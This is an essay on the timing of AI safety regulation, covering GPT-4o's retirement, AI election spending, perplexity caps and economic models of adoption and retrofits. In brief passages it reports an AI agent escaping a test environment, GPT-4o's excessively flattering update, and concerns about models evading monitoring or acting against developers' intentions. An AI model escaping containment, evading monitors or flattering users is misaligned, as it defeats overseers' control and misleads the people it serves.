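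Many of the protesters described a relationship with the model. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week the model was withdrawn. More than 33% described the chatbot as more than a tool and 22% described it as a companion, according to The Free Press Journal. The people posting cared enough to write about the change, so the shares among ordinary users were probably much lower.

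On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would again remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models now offered more warmth and control over style. That figure understates the model's appeal, because people without a subscription could not choose it. It also amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

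OpenAI did not give safety as a reason for withdrawing GPT-4o, although it could have cited an April 2025 update that made the model so flattering that the company reversed it. Safety may have influenced the company privately, but in the same announcement it promised to reduce unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses". The episode is therefore evidence of how users react to losing a model, but no safety requirement caused the loss.

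This time the protests did not bring GPT-4o back to ChatGPT. The #keep4o movement accused OpenAI of "a calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), complaining of short notice and broken promises about how long the model would last. Some users began building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, software developers could still use GPT-4o after its removal from ChatGPT.

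The protest delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months, which OpenAI used to add some of the model's qualities to its successors. A regulator could allow a similar transition period, but that would not help if users were attached to the hazard itself. GPT-4o was known for a people-pleasing style (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026), so a rule against excessive flattery would have removed part of what its admirers liked. By contrast, few people would notice a new filter for questions about biological weapons.

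### Money in American elections

Two networks of super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, fought over AI policy in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

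The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The Intercept counted slightly less spending on Bores, $21.3 million, or 42% of what the two networks spent on all the primaries, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

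The November results were worse for Leading the Future. Groups linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost, and voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

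Election results may understate the effect of this spending. Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that Leading the Future aimed to punish legislators who promote state AI rules. If the $8.1 million spent against Bores deterred other legislators from proposing bills, vote counts would not show it.

Federal attempts to override state AI laws have also had limited success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. In early December 2026, California's law was still in force.

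These campaigns are mainly about how much to regulate AI and who should do it. But the laws in California, New York and Illinois also cover models already in use, so overriding them would remove requirements on existing systems as well as new ones.

### Companies that asked for rules

Some companies have supported regulation that applies to them. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, before it became law. It already published a safety framework of the kind the law requires, so complying would take it little work compared with a rival starting from nothing. That gives Anthropic a commercial motive to support the law, but the advantage would be over other large developers. Companies with smaller revenues do not have to publish a framework, so the law does little to keep newcomers out.

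OpenAI made a broader proposal on November 30, 2026, when Altman and Brockman suggested that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they did not name the first limit, who would check compliance, or any penalty for breaking the agreement.

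The proposal would not affect existing products unless the first limit were below the level of today's models. It is evidence that OpenAI might accept limits on future development, but not that it would accept changes to ChatGPT.

The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A model that gives the correct next token an average probability of 1/8 (geometric mean) has a perplexity of 8. Researchers often use its natural logarithm, called the loss, which here is about 2.1. Lower values mean better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's figures a few days earlier and proposed that developers stop at agreed levels until they could understand and monitor their models better.

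In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published his company's figures, but listed three drawbacks. The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

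Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make a model's loss look worse without making the model less useful. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a capable model that never uses the letter Z. If 1% of the tokens in a test contain a Z and the model gives each a probability of one in a million, those tokens add about 0.14 to its loss (0.01 × 13.8). That would raise a perplexity of 8 to about 9.2, although the model might be just as good at writing software.

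Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. He would also track a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

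Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity does not measure progress outside pretraining, so the two companies disagree less than it might seem from their exchange. Larsen and colleagues, who work for neither company, think the limit would be good, but that other ways of slowing development would be better.

### Concern or commercial advantage?

Rules that companies propose for themselves could protect them from competitors. If proving that a model has adequate safeguards costs $50 million, that is 0.5% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion a year and 25% for one earning $200 million. The leading companies could also gain from stopping together, since each could spend less on training without losing customers to the others. But a cap on ability would protect them poorly from smaller developers, because it would stop the leaders first and give the others time to catch up.

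Spending money or giving up an advantage is better evidence of concern than writing an essay. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki accepted that publishing OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". But an AI agent had just escaped from a test environment, so the company also had practical reasons to stop.

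Outside checks would provide stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place independent evaluators inside the company, who would report incidents and have access comparable to that of its own risk teams. If the evaluators publish findings that embarrass Anthropic and still keep their access, that will be stronger evidence than the plan.

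Brockman's position is harder to interpret, because he signed a proposal for limits on superintelligence but is also a major donor to a network that campaigns for light regulation. He may want one national standard instead of many state laws, or he may prefer limits that companies set for themselves. OpenAI could help settle the question by supporting a law with an independent checker and real penalties, especially if the law covered ChatGPT's current models and exempted small competitors. A company seeking mainly to hold back newcomers would want strict rules for new models and an exemption for its own current models.

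## When should AI safety requirements be set?

The executives who asked for a pause in the AI Act argued that the technical standards were not ready. Critics of the later delay argued that companies would use the extra time to sell more exempt systems. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, had described this trade-off in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

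One of Collingridge's examples was the car. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that in 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution cars would cause. By the 1960s the pollution was obvious, and California was trying to fit pollution-control devices to millions of cars already on the road.

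*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on about forty years of environmental and safety regulation, concludes that the dilemma Collingridge described is real but less disabling than his wording suggests. A new technology often does harm in a familiar way. Regulators could predict the effects of a new engine's soot, for example, without understanding the engine in detail. Rules usually came late and then caught up, which is good enough only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. The article finds that regulators have had more trouble with newly discovered causes of harm, risks that depend on how people respond to a technology, and broad capabilities that are hard to define.

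AI poses both familiar and unfamiliar risks. Security specialists understand how a criminal could use a model to break into a bank's computers, but they have much less experience with systems that act against their developers' intentions.

### The case for acting early

The usual argument for setting rules early is lock-in, meaning that a technology becomes hard to change once it is in use. The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote in 1980 that choices become fixed in equipment, investments and habits, so that most of the original flexibility soon disappears. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes him to explain why the first American hearings on AI deserve attention. Old boilers and petrol pumps fit his description well, but a provider can add a filter to a hosted AI model about as cheaply after release as before. Lock-in is therefore a strong argument for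 early rules mainly when they require measures that developers must build in during training, or changes that would disrupt customers' products if made later.

Politics can also make a late rule harder to pass. In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) describes regulation as a race between policymakers, who are learning what the rules should be, and an industry whose political power grows with its sales. That power depends on how many voters the industry employs, how much the public likes it, how much money it has and where its supporters live. He cites the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

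Callander does not test his argument, and the AI industry's first large election campaign went badly in 2026. But companies can get rules delayed without winning elections, and the EU gave makers of high-risk systems at least another year to comply. Callander also warns that the first companies in a market can lobby for standards that favour their own technical approach, which would push later entrants to copy it. Early rules carry this risk as well as late ones, because a regulator may have only a few companies to consult at the start.

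Early rules can also prevent harm that would occur before a retrofit was ready. People died in two Amtrak crashes while railroads were still installing automatic brakes. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that AI makes this worse, because companies keep deploying it in critical services where they may recognise a problem only after it has done serious damage. The best counterargument is that delaying AI can also harm people. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, point out that a powerful AI system might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. Their point applies to rules that slow AI down, but much less to rules that require a cheap safeguard without postponing a release.

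### The case for waiting

Winter and Bullock think governments are very bad at predicting technology. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight. But two examples can't establish a general rule, and Sweden's 1959 requirement for rollover protection on new tractors worked very well. For that requirement, Sweden only had to predict that tractors would continue to tip over.

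A mistaken rule can also be hard to remove. Companies invest in complying with it, and those that have already spent the money may defend it in court, as California's truckers did. A legislature can reduce this risk by putting a review date in the law, or by stating the result it wants and leaving the method to developers. However, a review gives opponents another chance to weaken a good rule, and stating a result works only if a regulator can measure it.

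Safeguards may also improve while a government waits. A law written in 2023 might have required developers to remove dangerous knowledge from finished models, but later tests found that such removal does not last. Filtering the training data now looks more durable. But companies have less reason to develop a safeguard that nobody will require. American railroads developed their braking system only after Congress ordered them to install it.

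The last argument for waiting is that people discover many harms only by using a technology. Testers can find out whether a model will explain how to make a weapon, but would have had trouble predicting how attached some users would become to GPT-4o. This argument supports releasing a product on a small scale first, and it supports a wide release only if the company can reverse the release.

### A two-period example

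A simple calculation can compare setting a safety requirement now with waiting. Suppose that building a safety measure into a new system costs 10, while adding it later costs 40, and that the hazard it addresses is real with probability p. If the government waits and the hazard is real, people suffer harm valued at H before the retrofit. If it acts now, the early standard proves wrong with probability q, in which case companies must redo the work as a retrofit.

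Acting now costs 10, plus 40 if the hazard is real and the standard is wrong, for an expected total of 10 + 40pq. Waiting costs p(40 + H). Acting now is therefore cheaper if

p > 10 / (40(1 − q) + H)

| Chance that the early standard is wrong (q) | Harm while waiting (H) | Act now if the hazard is at least this likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 25% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 20 | 25% |

If there is a 50% chance of choosing the wrong standard, the probability of the hazard has to be 50% rather than 25% to justify setting the requirement early. Adding a harm half as large as the cost of the retrofit lowers that threshold back to 25%.

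The answer also depends on the measure. For a filter on a hosted model, the later cost might be 12 instead of 40. With q at 50% and no harm while waiting, the threshold would be 10/6, or more than 100%, so acting early would not be worthwhile even if the hazard were certain. Filtering training data might cost $1 million before training and $101 million afterwards, including retraining the model. With the same q and H, acting early would be worthwhile if the hazard were at least 2% likely. A single date for all AI safety requirements would therefore be too early for some measures or too late for others.

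The formula assumes that even a wrong standard prevents the harm until companies replace it. If a wrong standard prevents nothing, the threshold in the last row rises from 25% to 33%. The formula also assumes that waiting reveals for free whether the hazard is real, that an early rule delays no benefits, and that it doesn't matter who pays. Expected cost may also be a poor guide to a harm that nobody could repair.

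Most importantly for this subject, the example leaves out resistance. It assumes that companies carry out the retrofit once the hazard is known. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance that incumbents block it, in which case the hazard does 200 of harm. The expected cost of leaving the problem until later rises from 40 to 88 (0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 200), and the threshold in the second row falls from 50% to 23%. The more resistance a government expects to a later retrofit, the stronger its reason to act before the technology spreads.

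### What the economic models assume

Economists have studied the related question of how quickly society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, after which some industries cannot switch back. The damage is proportional to the new technology's capabilities. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

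In this model, an industry should switch when

this year's gain > μ × λ × η × L

where μ is the current probability that the technology will ever cause a disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if so, η is the probability that the industry could not switch back, and L is what it would then lose, discounted to the present.

In their illustration, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, the average wait for one is 20 years, and half of the industries that adopt the new technology cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%. The best adoption path starts slowly and then speeds up. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years when it improves by 3.8%.

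Acemoglu and Lensman find that a more capable technology should be adopted more slowly, because it does more damage in a disaster and a short delay sacrifices relatively little when the long-term benefits are enormous. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, a more capable technology should be adopted faster. They also find that companies switch to the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this with a separate tax for each industry, or reduce the problem by temporarily banning the technology where it could do the most harm. They think these findings support the EU's approach of regulating AI according to its use.

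The 40-year figure is an illustration, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are. The figure also depends on the assumption that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning". His paper *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) assumes instead that people learn about harm by using AI, and that wider use reveals it more quickly.

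His two-period model can be illustrated with a technology that brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, does damage of 3 per period. Adopting it for a single period is worthwhile if the probability that it is harmful is below 33%. With two periods, full adoption in the first reveals whether the technology is harmful, and people can stop using it in the second if it is. Ignoring discounting, adoption is then worthwhile up to a probability of 50%, because the expected benefit of continuing only if the technology is harmless can offset an expected loss in the first period.

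This changes if adoption is irreversible. In Gans's model, at a 25% probability of harm, it is best to adopt a reversible technology fully, but an irreversible one only three-quarters of the way in the first period. This supports letting companies release hosted AI models, which they can withdraw, faster than open-weight ones. Gans's model fits gradual harms better than a single catastrophe, because people can learn little from a catastrophe in time to avoid it.

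A regulator can also gather some evidence before a wide release. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) propose a two-stage policy. The regulator either allows a release immediately or requires a limited trial first. If there is a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow the release. They find that a tax on expected harm works less well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each one believes.

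Two papers from 2026 consider how a regulator should limit the speed of development. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use with learning from the passage of time. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a company knows at least as much as the regulator, but gives more weight to the gains and less to the harms than society does. They also assume that nobody can reverse the technology once a company has scaled it up.

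Their solution is a cap on how far the company may scale up by each date, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. They prove that this cap gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows or wants within those assumptions. The regulator sets the cap at the level where it would stop if it ran the technology itself. A company that cares less about the harms but still stays below the cap has probably learned something that makes caution worthwhile for society too. In a version of the model with a limited number of technology levels, the cap is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. But the model includes no rival countries, and it assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap perfectly and set it correctly from its own information.

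In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan examines two promises that a government might make together: a limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a limit on how far development falls behind schedule. In the paper's main scenario, the most advanced model would exceed the risk limit about 57-fold without new safety research. A company would need at least 17.2 months to reduce the risk enough, even if it used all its computing power for that research. Development can take at most 30 months, which includes 18 months at full speed and 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed (17.2 ÷ 30), no rule would allow the government to keep both promises.

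Gan's preferred plan is to do the safety research first and then follow the original development schedule. Computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, so research that would have taken half of a company's computers takes only an eighth of them if the company starts a year late. The company can use the rest for more safety research. If research is just productive enough for this plan to fulfil both promises, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two years.

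These inputs are judgements, mostly from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The argument about order is sounder than the percentages, because a pause that starts after a dangerous model is running cannot undo the risk people have already faced.

### Rules that start later and exemptions that end

Governments can also use sunrise rules, which they adopt now and apply later. Serkin and Vandenbergh call their version "prospective grandfathering" and base it on the zoning practice of giving an existing business time before it must close. In the cases they list, American cities gave adult businesses between one and eight years. A Pennsylvania court found 90 days too short, and courts in some states reject the practice altogether. Serkin and Vandenbergh propose a far longer period, about thirty years, for gas-fired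 power plants.

A long delay before a requirement takes effect lowers the present value of the loss it causes. At 6% interest, a $1 billion loss thirty years from now is equivalent to about $170 million today, which weakens a claim for compensation. A delay that long would not work for AI, and a $1 billion loss in two years is still equivalent to about $890 million today. But AI companies also need less time to recover the cost of a model. For them, the main benefit of advance notice would be practical, because a developer that knows the rule before a training run can filter the data while that is still easy.

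The weakness of a sunrise rule is that legislators can move the date. Congress postponed both the end of old-fashioned light bulbs and the switch to high-definition television after industry resisted, as Serkin and Vandenbergh note, although both changes eventually happened. The EU also postponed its high-risk AI rules, a kind of sunrise rule, before they took effect. A legislature can make a date more credible by having the necessary standards ready and by telling companies in advance which failures would justify an extension.

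An exemption with an end date is a similar compromise, and the EU chose it for older general-purpose models. It should cost companies especially little where products change quickly. If companies replace half of their exempt systems each year, an exemption that ends after three years forces changes to only an eighth of them (0.5³). Those are likely to be the hardest to replace, so a regulator might still need to help a hospital whose supplier has gone out of business. But the deadline would prevent a small group of old systems from staying exempt for decades, as old coal plants did.

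### Duties that depend on what a model can do

A law can base the start of a duty on a model's abilities instead of a date. For example, it might require stronger protection against theft once a model can carry out a serious cyberattack without expert help. Such a rule applies regardless of when the model was released, so companies have no exempt group of older models to preserve. It also avoids imposing costs for an ability that never appears. Regulators could retest an old model when people find better ways to use it.

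The difficulty is measuring how dangerous a model is. California uses computing power as a proxy for ability, which is easy to know before training starts, but two models can use the same amount of computing and differ greatly in what they can do. A direct test comes closer to measuring the hazard, but the developer can run it only on a trained model, when it is too late to filter the data. Regulators could address this by making each result count for the next model too, so that if one model came close to the threshold, the developer would have to filter the data for its successor. The limit on monthly risk that Gan studies would probably be even harder to enforce, because it relies on outside assessors to judge the probability of a catastrophe.

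Tests are also sometimes wrong. Suppose that 10% of models have a dangerous ability, and a test detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. The test would then correctly flag 9% of all models and wrongly flag another 9%, so half of the flagged models would be harmless. It would therefore make sense for a flag to first require a step that is easy to reverse, such as restricting access while testers look more closely, and to require expensive retraining only in confirmed cases.

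Liability leaves the timing to companies, which often know more about their systems than a regulator does. A company that would have to pay for harm has a reason to add a safeguard as soon as it is worthwhile, without waiting for a standard. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a $200 million safeguard would lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point, saving society $1 billion on average. A company with $10 billion would save only $100 million of its own money on average, so it would not pay for the safeguard.

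Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap if insurers were willing to cover such losses and able to judge the risk. Victims would also have to show which model caused the harm, which could be hard if someone had downloaded and changed the model. Liability is therefore more promising for harms that are frequent, traceable and small enough to compensate than for a catastrophe.

### Requiring only the means to act later

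Collingridge's answer was to make decisions that are easy to correct. In Croy's account, these are decisions where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it at little cost. Genus and Stirling add that later writers have neglected other remedies he suggested, such as keeping alternatives available so that society does not depend on one technology, and limiting how much other systems rely on it.

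A government could require AI developers to keep records of a model's training data, monitor how people use the model, and retain the ability to update or withdraw it. In the two-period example, suppose these preparations cost 3 now and reduce the cost of a later retrofit from 40 to 15. With q at 50% and H at 20, preparing is the cheapest choice if the probability of the hazard is between 12% (3/25) and about 47% (7/15). Below that range, waiting is cheapest, and above it, building in the full measure immediately is cheapest.

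Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to pay for without predicting the mistakes it will have to correct. His objection works against the extreme version of Collingridge's view, that useful prediction is impossible, but it is weaker against a few preparations that would help with many different problems. For example, a way to withdraw a hosted model would be useful whether the problem turned out to be flattery, cyberattacks or something nobody has thought of yet.

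Winter and Bullock apply the same idea to governments. They would avoid strict rules for now but spend heavily on expert staff, secure testing and flexible legal powers, because these take years to build. They argue that even a 5% chance of helping would justify the spending. Callander's race is the main difficulty with their plan, because a regulator that knows exactly what to do may find that the legislature no longer dares to let it act. Callander suggests giving a dedicated agency authority over AI before the industry becomes too powerful, though he accepts that companies might come to control the agency.

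A strict requirement that developers be able to withdraw a model would ban open-weight releases, even if it didn't mention them, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. A government might decide that a ban is justified for the most dangerous models, but that would be a major policy decision, and many businesses and researchers would lose access to open models they value. A milder version could require extra testing before developers publish the weights, when they can still decide not to.

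### Where the comparison with older technologies fails

The history of retrofits is a better guide to the politics of AI than to its costs. Power companies could keep a boiler running for fifty years, but AI companies often replace a hosted model within months. Many exemptions for individual models should therefore stop mattering as the models are replaced, with little action from regulators. OpenAI's users delayed the retirement of GPT-4o in ChatGPT by only about six months.

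This reassurance does not apply to everything built around a model. An exempt hiring tool can stay on sale in the EU for years, and copies of open-weight models can last as long as anyone wants to keep them. Models without safeguards may appeal most to the people safeguards are meant to stop, so the most dangerous copies could stay in use longest.

Governments also had time to learn from the repeated harms of older technologies. Coal plants damaged people's lungs year after year, and tractors killed farmers one at a time, so a late rule could still prevent most of the future deaths. Some AI harms, such as biased hiring, also build up gradually. But if a model helped somebody start a pandemic, most of the harm might occur before any regulator could order a change. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the good safety record of civil aviation and nuclear power partly to safeguards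 that designers built in before an accident, and to the small number of competent organisations involved. A similar approach could work for the few companies that train the most advanced models, but not for the millions of people who can download a model.

AI may also make retrofits cheaper. Winter and Bullock report that, at some leading developers, AI already writes a large majority of the code for the next generation of systems. Similar tools could help a bank find old encryption or a company adapt its product to a safer model. They would do less to speed up the parts that depend on people, such as agreeing on a standard or persuading a legislature to keep its deadline. AI can also create the need for a retrofit, as it did in December 2026 by finding weaknesses in encryption that banks had expected to use for years.

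Cheaper retrofits would make the case for waiting somewhat stronger, but the effect would be small if waiting could cause great harm. In the two-period example, suppose AI cut the cost of a retrofit from 40 to 20. With q at 50% and H, the harm while waiting, at 20, the threshold for acting early would rise from 25% to 33%. If H were 200, it would rise only from 4.5% to 4.8%.
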